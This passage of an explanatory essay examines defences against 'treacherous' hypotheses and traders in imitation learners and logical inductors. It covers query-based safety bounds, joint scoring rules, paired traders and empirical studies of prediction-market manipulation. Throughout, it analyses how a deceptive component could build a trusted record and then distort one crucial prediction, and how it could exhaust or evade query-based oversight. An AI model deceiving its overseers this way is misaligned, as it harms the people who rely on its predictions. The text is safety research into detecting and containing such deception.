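An influence limit does not protect a single important prediction, but a system that can ask for help may be able to. Cohen and colleagues describe an imitation learner, which learns to act as a particular person would. It considers every model of that person that still has enough weight to be plausible, and gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the person what to do.

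For example, if one model of a driver gives braking a probability of 0.9 and accelerating 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the learner brakes with probability 0.1, accelerates with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.8. If both models gave braking about 0.9, it would rarely ask.

As long as the correct model is among the plausible ones, the learner is no more likely to take an action by itself than the person would be. Suppose the first model of the driver is correct. The learner accelerates by itself with probability 0.1. It asks the driver with probability 0.8, and the driver then accelerates with probability 0.1, which adds $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$. The total is 0.18, compared with 0.10 if the driver had made every decision. In general, if the learner asks with probability $\theta$, no action is more than $1+\theta$ times as likely in that step as it would be if the person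 had decided.

The extra risk can build up while the learner keeps asking, so the number of queries matters for safety as well as convenience. According to Michael Cohen's post about the work, queries rapidly become rare. The main theorem puts an upper limit on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the person had acted throughout. Cohen and colleagues present their results as the first finite error bounds for an agent in a general environment, whereas earlier results covered only behaviour in the limit. The theorem requires the learner to give some prior weight to a correct model of the person. Cohen thinks this is possible because the learner can be bigger than the person it imitates.

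In the comments, one reader described a case where the learner has to ask very often. Suppose there are 100 hypotheses about the person, one honest and 99 treacherous, and 100 decisions. On 99 of the decisions, a different treacherous hypothesis differs from all the others. On the remaining one, all the treacherous hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action, and only the honest hypothesis differs. Because exactly one hypothesis differs from the rest on every decision, the learner can't tell which decision is dangerous and has to ask every time.

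The number of queries in such cases grows like one over the prior weight of the truth, whereas a mixture's log loss grows only with the logarithm of that quantity. The reader thought that a correct model of a person probably has a prior weight below $2^{-10^{14}}$, which would make the number of queries impossibly large.

Cohen noted that the days are not quite symmetrical, because some treacherous hypotheses drop out, but he accepted the conclusion and added that the bound he had proved was even worse. He still found the example "pretty preposterous" as a picture of the real world, because most models that start with more weight than the truth would fail to predict even the first paragraph the learner sees, so observations would eliminate them quickly. Once only capable models remained, the number of queries would depend on how much weight the correct model had compared with the treacherous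 ones.

Another comment turns this idea into a rule for cases with two possible actions and hypotheses that make definite predictions. Suppose the treacherous hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most $m$, and the honest one has at least $h$. The learner first discards every hypothesis with a weight below $h$. For each decision, it adds up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses on each side. It follows the heavier side if that side leads by more than $m$ or if nobody supports the other action, and otherwise it asks. The treacherous hypotheses can't reverse a lead of more than $m$, because they don't have enough weight. The number of queries is roughly

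$$\log\frac{1}{m}+\frac{m}{h}.$$

While the total remaining weight is much larger than $m$, the learner queries only when the two sides are almost equal, so each answer eliminates about half the weight. There can be only about $\log(1/m)$ such queries. After that, each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight at least $h$, which allows about $m/h$ more queries. If $m$ is 1 percent and $h$ is 0.01 percent, the learner asks about 107 times instead of perhaps 10,000. As in the two-trader examples, the result depends on the starting ratio of treacherous to honest weight.

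One respondent agreed that this settles the problem for definite predictions but expected the number of queries to grow like $(m/h)^2$ if the person's behaviour is partly random. The respondent thought there was a significant probability that $m/h$ is $2^{100}$ or more. Even a moderate ratio could add a lot of computation, because an efficient system would probably run only one hypothesis most of the time, and the rule would require it to run many. Many systems might also stop to ask for help at the same moment.

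One commenter proposed reducing the ratio by changing the prior. The learner would choose a program for the laws of physics by its shortness, then pick a random simple machine with many internal states to turn the program's output into predictions. An honest program would no longer be disadvantaged by needing long directions to its camera. Another commenter was "kind of scared" of relying on this, because an attacker could exploit any remaining error in the prior.

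The obvious source of help in a logical inductor is the deductive process. An engineer who must decide about a reactor on day 1,000 could refuse to act on a price if rich traders disagreed about it, and search longer for a proof. This could stop an attack that needs only one false price, as long as an honest trader was rich enough for its disagreement to trigger the search. But the proof might not arrive in time, and for an undecidable sentence it would never arrive. The engineer could also consult a mathematician or a slower program, but then the system's safety would depend on that answer being right.

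Measuring disagreement would be harder than in a mixture, because traders submit orders instead of probabilities. One option is to look for the price at which each trader would neither buy nor sell. A rich honest trader that places no orders about the reactor doesn't have such a price, so it would not trigger a query.

A treacherous trader could also raise false alarms. If disagreement cost nothing, the trader could force a query every day. The designer could require each dissenter to stake a cent on its claim and lose it if the answer contradicted the claim. Treacherous traders with a dollar between them could then force at most 100 false alarms before they had to earn more money. Each answer would also settle the bets on the queried sentence and release the honest traders' money.

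The engineer would also lose the most useful prices, the ones that come long before a proof, because reasonable traders are most likely to disagree about those.

### Paired traders

A predictor can sometimes distort a decision without any false prediction being exposed. Garrabrant's rich trader does this when it keeps an agent from taking 10 dollars. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* addresses the same problem for experts who advise a decision-maker. The post *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* illustrates the problem using two actions, the first with a 50 percent chance of success and the second with a 20 percent chance. An expert's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result of the chosen action.

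If the expert is honest, the decision-maker picks the first action and the expert's score is $\ln 0.5$, or about −0.69. If the expert claims that the first action has only a 10 percent chance of success, the decision-maker picks the second. Its result is easier to predict, so the expert's expected score rises to about −0.50. The lie goes undiscovered because nobody tries the first action.

In an earlier solution, the decision-maker chooses every action with at least a small probability and divides the expert's score by the probability of the chosen action. Like Garrabrant's random exploration, this requires taking some terrible actions. Hudson's method instead uses two experts and rewards each with its own score minus the other's. If both know the same facts, a more predictable action raises both scores equally, so neither gains by steering the decision toward it.

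The decision-maker judges each action by the more favourable of the two predictions. If one expert gives the first action a 10 percent chance of success and the other honestly gives it 50, the decision-maker still chooses it. The liar's expected score is then about −1.20, which is 0.51 less than the honest expert's −0.69. An expert that exaggerated, claiming a 90 percent chance of success for the second action, would get the decision-maker to choose it but would expect to score about 1.36 less than its honest rival. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where neither expert can gain by changing its own prediction, the decision-maker takes the best action and both experts are honest about it.

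The proof assumes that the experts have the same beliefs. If one expert knows nothing and always makes the same prediction, subtracting its score does not change what the other can gain by steering the decision. One remedy is to use two copies of the same model, but this works only if each copy treats the other's prediction as something it cannot influence.

A commenter asked whether a logical inductor could use duplicate traders in the same way. Hudson replied that zero-sum competition could probably work with minor changes to the formalism. The discussion suggests splitting each trader into two with the same knowledge and making one's gains the other's losses. Traders in an ordinary logical inductor already compete for limited money, but the richest trader with a particular piece of knowledge may have no equally informed rival. It can then gain by steering the agent towards actions whose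 results it can predict.

Pairing traders solves only part of the problem. Prices conditional on an action the agent never takes may be left over from when the market was less sure what the agent would do. They might be reasonable, but traders earn nothing by correcting them if they are wrong. Pairing also requires that the traders cannot cooperate and do not care about later rounds.

Another difficulty is that exact copies place the same orders and make the same profit, so the difference between their earnings is always zero. If traders earned only that difference, accurate ones would never grow richer than inaccurate ones, and the market would stop learning which traders to trust. The designer would have to keep the ordinary competition between pairs and add the zero-sum contest within each pair.

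Even then, the contest would discourage only traders that want to keep their money. A treacherous trader's copy turns treacherous on the same day and makes the same losing bets, so neither takes money from the other. Pairing the treacherous trader with its honest twin would work better, because the twin would win the contest when the treacherous trader turned. But the two place identical orders before that day, so the designer could not use their trading records to choose the right partner.

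## What happens when people spend money to move prediction markets

People have been losing money on purpose to move election odds since the nineteenth century, and economists have done so in experiments. In the busiest markets, prices usually recovered within hours or days. In small ones, about half of a distortion could remain two months later.

### Attacks that faded quickly

On 15 October 2004, the price of a bet on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 points out of 100 within minutes on the exchange TradeSports. The exchange confirmed that a single investor's large trades had caused the fall, and a blogger accused the seller of trying to help John Kerry. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) examined every trade from those weeks and found that the attack's effect was no longer statistically detectable five minutes after it began. The effect of an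 earlier attack, which pushed the price down 13 points in 14 minutes, took about 45 minutes to wear off.

If the October seller had bought the shares back at once, they would have lost more than a tenth of the money invested. But they had invested only about $20,000, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported the price fall. A full-page advertisement there would have cost $200,000. Rhode and Strumpf don't count the attack as a failure, because the seller may have wanted headlines more than a lasting change in the price.

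They also attacked markets themselves, placing randomly chosen bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential campaign. These bets amounted to about 2 percent of all trading. Two of the markets depended on the candidates' shares of the vote, so when they attacked only one, the other showed what would have happened without the attack. Prices jumped at first but typically returned to their old level within a few hours.

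The betting market in New York between 1880 and 1944 faced better-funded attackers. In 1916, bettors wagered $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the election campaigns spent. Party officials bet openly, and Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic machine, reputedly kept a special fund for betting. Newspapers often accused the parties of betting to improve their candidates' odds. Rhode and Strumpf find that prices moved during these alleged attacks and returned to near their old level within days. They also find that slight favourites lost more often than slight underdogs, as one might expect if parties paid to push their candidates just past even odds, but the pattern is too weak to rule out chance.

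### A wall of orders

*Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) studies almost 300,000 transactions on the exchange Intrade. It finds that one trader in the 2012 election made more than a third of all bets on Mitt Romney to win, held a price in place for hours at a time, and lost $6.88 million.

The trader mostly left large standing orders to buy Romney shares and sell Obama shares. Suppose such an order offers to buy 10,000 Romney shares at 30 cents. When bad news for Romney arrives, other traders sell, but the price stays at 30 cents until they have sold the trader all 10,000. The enforcer in the bridge problem uses the same method to keep the price of a successful crossing high.

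On Election Day, Intrade's prices barely moved for several hours while prices on Betfair, a rival exchange, changed sharply. The trader withdrew the orders just as voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls, and Intrade's price immediately moved to match Betfair's. Rothschild and Sethi don't know who the trader was, but they infer from the trades that the trader probably wanted to keep up donations, morale and turnout by making Romney's chances look better.

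For the last few months of the campaign, Obama's price was 5 to 10 points lower on Intrade than on Betfair. Anyone could have bought Obama shares on Intrade and sold them on Betfair, but this tied up a lot of money because neither exchange took account of bets on the other. With prices of 65 and 72 cents, for example, a trader would have had to deposit 65 cents on Intrade and 28 on Betfair to earn 7 cents. Betfair's contracts were also in pounds, which added exchange-rate risk.

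A rich trader in a logical inductor would find it harder to keep the prices of two equivalent sentences apart. Once the deductive process has published the equivalence, even a poor trader can close the gap, because Budgeter doesn't limit riskless trades. The two prices would then be equal, but both could still be wrong.

### Two months on Manifold

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, a website where users bet with a play currency that they could turn into charitable donations. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought "yes" shares in the first group until the price rose by 5 points, bought "no" shares in the second until it fell by 5 points, and did nothing in the third. They left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move this far.

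| Time after the bets | Gap between the "yes" and "no" groups |
|---|---|
| At once | about 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the distortion remained after two months. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that earlier research mostly could not detect such effects. In historical cases, we can't observe what the price would have been without the attack, and the Iowa experiment consisted of only 15 bets.

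The Manifold markets were small, with an average of 27 traders each when the experimenters bet. In markets with at least the median number of traders, 33 percent of the distortion disappeared in the first week, compared with 17 percent in the rest. Recovery was also faster in markets where the forecasting site Metaculus had an estimate for the same question, at 47 percent compared with 23 percent in those without one. Neither difference is statistically strong, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

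In a follow-up on 110 markets, Rasooly and Rozzi traded in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. They moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Even with real money at stake, prices again recovered only partly over the following six days.

In the model, a price that somebody spends money to move may not fully return for two reasons. First, on Manifold, a program sells shares from a stock of "yes" and "no" shares and sets the price by how many of each it has left. If it starts with 1,000 of each, somebody who spends about 106 units of currency gets 201 "yes" shares and moves the price from 0.50 to 0.55, where it stays until somebody else trades. Second, traders who dislike risk will bet only a limited amount against the new price. In a simulation with 11 traders who had 100 units each and very different beliefs, the price went only about 40 percent of the way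 back.

The second reason is that traders may learn from the price itself. Rasooly and Rozzi let each trader's new belief be

$$\pi' = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)\pi,$$

where $\pi$ is the old belief, $p$ is the price, and $\lambda$ is how far the trader trusts the price. If $\lambda$ is one half, a trader who believed 0.50 and sees a price of 0.55 now believes 0.525, and so sees only half as much profit in correcting the error. If $\lambda$ is 1, nobody corrects it at all.

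Only the second reason carries over to a logical inductor. MarketMaker has no limited stock of shares and uses only the current day's orders, so a treacherous trader's purchase on Monday has no direct effect on Tuesday's price. But some traders may treat Monday's price as evidence and keep the price distorted. They would lose money in the long run if most such price jumps were false, but before the treacherous trader turned, its bets moved prices towards the truth, so traders who followed them made money.

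### How a manipulator's losses can pay for accuracy

The economist Robin Hanson argues that manipulators make market prices more accurate on average. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he responds to the worry that oil and coal companies would distort a market on climate change. He grants that a manipulator who buys will raise the price if everyone else's trades stay the same. But other traders expect to win money from manipulators, so the chance that one is present leads them to trade more and collect more information.

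*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) gives the formal argument, adapting a model by Albert Kyle in which informed traders hide among people who trade for other reasons. The manipulator has a target price and suffers a penalty that grows with the square of the price's distance from it. Other traders don't know the target, but if they know that manipulators aim 10 points too high on average, they can subtract the 10 points, so the average target has no effect on prices. Informed traders profit from the remaining, unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading.

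A simple version of Kyle's model shows how this can improve the price. A market-maker sees only the total order and sets the price at its best estimate of a share's value. Let $\sigma_v$ be the standard deviation of that value and $\sigma_u$ the standard deviation of the uninformed orders, which include the manipulator's. If $N$ traders have each paid to find out the true value, then

$$\text{each one's expected profit} = \frac{\sigma_v\,\sigma_u}{\sqrt{N}\,(N+1)}, \qquad \text{remaining variance} = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{N+1}.$$

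Suppose $\sigma_v\sigma_u$ is $10 and the research costs $3. One researcher expects to make $5 from trading, but two would make only $2.36 each, so only one does the research, and half of the original variance remains. If a manipulator doubles $\sigma_u$, two researchers can make $4.71 each, and a third of the original variance remains. If $\sigma_u$ doubles again, four researchers can cover their costs, and a fifth remains.

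If the number of researchers were fixed, more manipulation would not change accuracy in this model, because the researchers would increase their bets in proportion. The improvement comes entirely from new researchers. The model also assumes that everyone can bet as much as they like. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), an earlier version of the work, also assumes that traders don't mind risk.

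Laboratory results are mixed. Hanson cites two experiments, one of which he published with Ryan Oprea and David Porter in 2006, and says manipulators in them failed to make prices less accurate. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, the experimenters asked outsiders to forecast an asset's value from its market price alone, and gave some traders a reason to care about the forecasts. Those traders tried to distort the price, but the experimenters found no evidence that the forecasts got worse.

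In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found the opposite. Well-funded manipulators whose only goal was to mislead forecasters destroyed the market's ability to combine information, and the forecasters who relied on it were misled. A treacherous trader resembles these manipulators after it turns on the market's users, since it has no other use for its money.

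Manipulators can also do harm without moving the price. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) had participants act as managers who could base decisions on a market's prices. When the managers suspected manipulation, they relied too little on the prices and chose worse policies, even if nobody was manipulating. An engineer who has read about treacherous traders might likewise rely too little on a logical inductor's accurate prices.

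### Would the argument work in a logical inductor?

Hanson and Oprea's argument works only if people can enter the market when they see a chance of profit and have money to bet. Hanson makes open entry an explicit condition. Every efficiently computable trader eventually enters a logical inductor, so entry is open in that sense, but each new trader brings only a tiny starting stake. Someone who notices a mispriced share on a human exchange can deposit a million dollars that afternoon, whereas in a logical inductor the money to oppose a treacherous trader must already be in the market and not tied up in other bets.

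The argument also relies on profits paying for research, but a trader in a logical inductor doesn't pay for research. It can use all the computing steps its time limit allows, whether it is rich or poor. Some programs do concentrate their steps on sentences whose prices have just jumped, so a distortion can lead them to study a sentence more. But these programs are already on the list, and they would do the same work if the jump offered them no profit. The treacherous trader's losses therefore pay for no new knowledge and only give more money to traders that already had the knowledge. This makes later prices more accurate but doesn't improve the price on the day of the turn.

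Other traders must also suspect manipulation, or they will mistake the manipulator's orders for information. In a logical inductor, programs that simulate the treacherous trader meet this condition, but the rest have access only to prices. If a rich trader has been right about prime numbers for a thousand days, a program that has learned from past prices has no reason to treat the next price jump that trader causes as noise.

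Finally, the correction has to come before anyone uses the price. A trader's orders can depend on the same day's prices, so a trader that already knows the sentence is false can sell more of it as the price rises. But a trader that starts checking the sentence only after seeing the distorted price can't use what it finds until the next day at the earliest, because it submitted its trading rule before MarketMaker set the prices. That is soon enough if the treacherous trader keeps up its attack for a month, but too late if an engineer has already relied on the price to switch on a reactor.

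Hanson claims that prices are more accurate on average, across everything a manipulator might want and everything the other traders might know. Even if all the conditions held, the price on one crucial day could still be badly wrong.

### Outside money and earned money

The human manipulators in these cases seem to have brought their money from outside the market. Party funds paid for bets in New York, and the Romney trader had to put up more and more cash as the position grew. Such traders can be dangerous because nothing in the market limits their budget. But their wealth gives other traders little reason to think that they know anything.

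A treacherous trader can spend only its stake and its winnings. Its honest twin may be just as rich, whereas an outsider's deposit gives no honest trader a matching fortune. But the treacherous trader's wealth, unlike the outsider's deposit, is real evidence of skill. A commenter on Overcoming Bias asked how somebody with true inside information could prove that they were not a manipulator. A long record of winning bets would be a natural answer, but a treacherous trader would also have that record.

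Experiments with outside money probably understate this part of the danger. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their small price changes lasted because the new prices looked plausible, and that much larger changes would have been less persuasive. A trader known for being right could make a larger change look plausible too. None of these studies tested a manipulator who had first won other traders' trust by betting well.

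Some human traders can also change the outcome instead of the price. The exchange Polymarket offers bets on whether bitcoin will rise over the next five minutes. Between February and April 2026, trading in bitcoin itself rose almost four times as much in the last ten seconds or so of a bet if a "yes" share still cost between 40 and 60 cents at the start of those seconds than if it cost more or less than that. About a quarter of the resulting movement in bitcoin's price reversed within ten seconds. This is what we would expect if people were buying or selling bitcoin to win their bets, though it doesn't prove that they were. Nobody can change whether a theorem is true, so a logical inductor is safe from this attack unless its sentences depend on somebody's actions, as they do in the bridge problem.

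### Misleading first and profiting later

Economists use the term "informed manipulation" for the reverse strategy, in which an insider first trades in the wrong direction at a loss and recovers the money later. In the equilibrium that Kyle studied in 1985, the insider always buys what is underpriced and sells what is overpriced. *Informed Manipulation* (Chakraborty and Yilmaz, 2004) shows that this result changes if the market isn't sure whether an insider exists.

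In their model, an asset is worth either 0 or 1, and a single trader buys one unit, sells one, or does nothing in each period. The trader may be an insider who knows the value, or someone who trades for unrelated reasons. Market-makers can't tell which, so they set prices according to the trades they have seen. The value becomes public only after the last period.

Suppose the asset is worthless and the insider sells in every period. The market-makers soon work out that it is worthless, the price falls almost to zero, and the insider earns almost nothing after that. If the insider sometimes buys instead, the trades look more like those of an uninformed person, and the price stays higher for later sales. A purchase costs at most one dollar, so with enough periods left, the insider gains more from the better prices than the purchase costs. Chakraborty and Yilmaz prove that with enough periods,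 the insider manipulates in this way in every equilibrium.

Such an insider distorts prices to get rich, unlike a treacherous trader, which builds up wealth so that it can distort prices later. A model by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque, which Chakraborty and Yilmaz discuss, comes closer to the treacherous trader's order of events. Their insider makes public statements, sometimes telling the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lying. But the statements cost nothing to make and the lies earn the insider money, whereas a treacherous trader pays for its lies with its winnings.

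The same trader could also use both strategies, one after the other. Before its turn, a trader in a logical inductor could push a price the wrong way for a few days, wait for programs that follow prices to join in, and then bet against them. The profit would have to come from those programs, because MarketMaker infers nothing from anyone's orders. A trader that only bet on the truth would miss this income, so the manipulator could have more money than its honest rival by the day of the turn.
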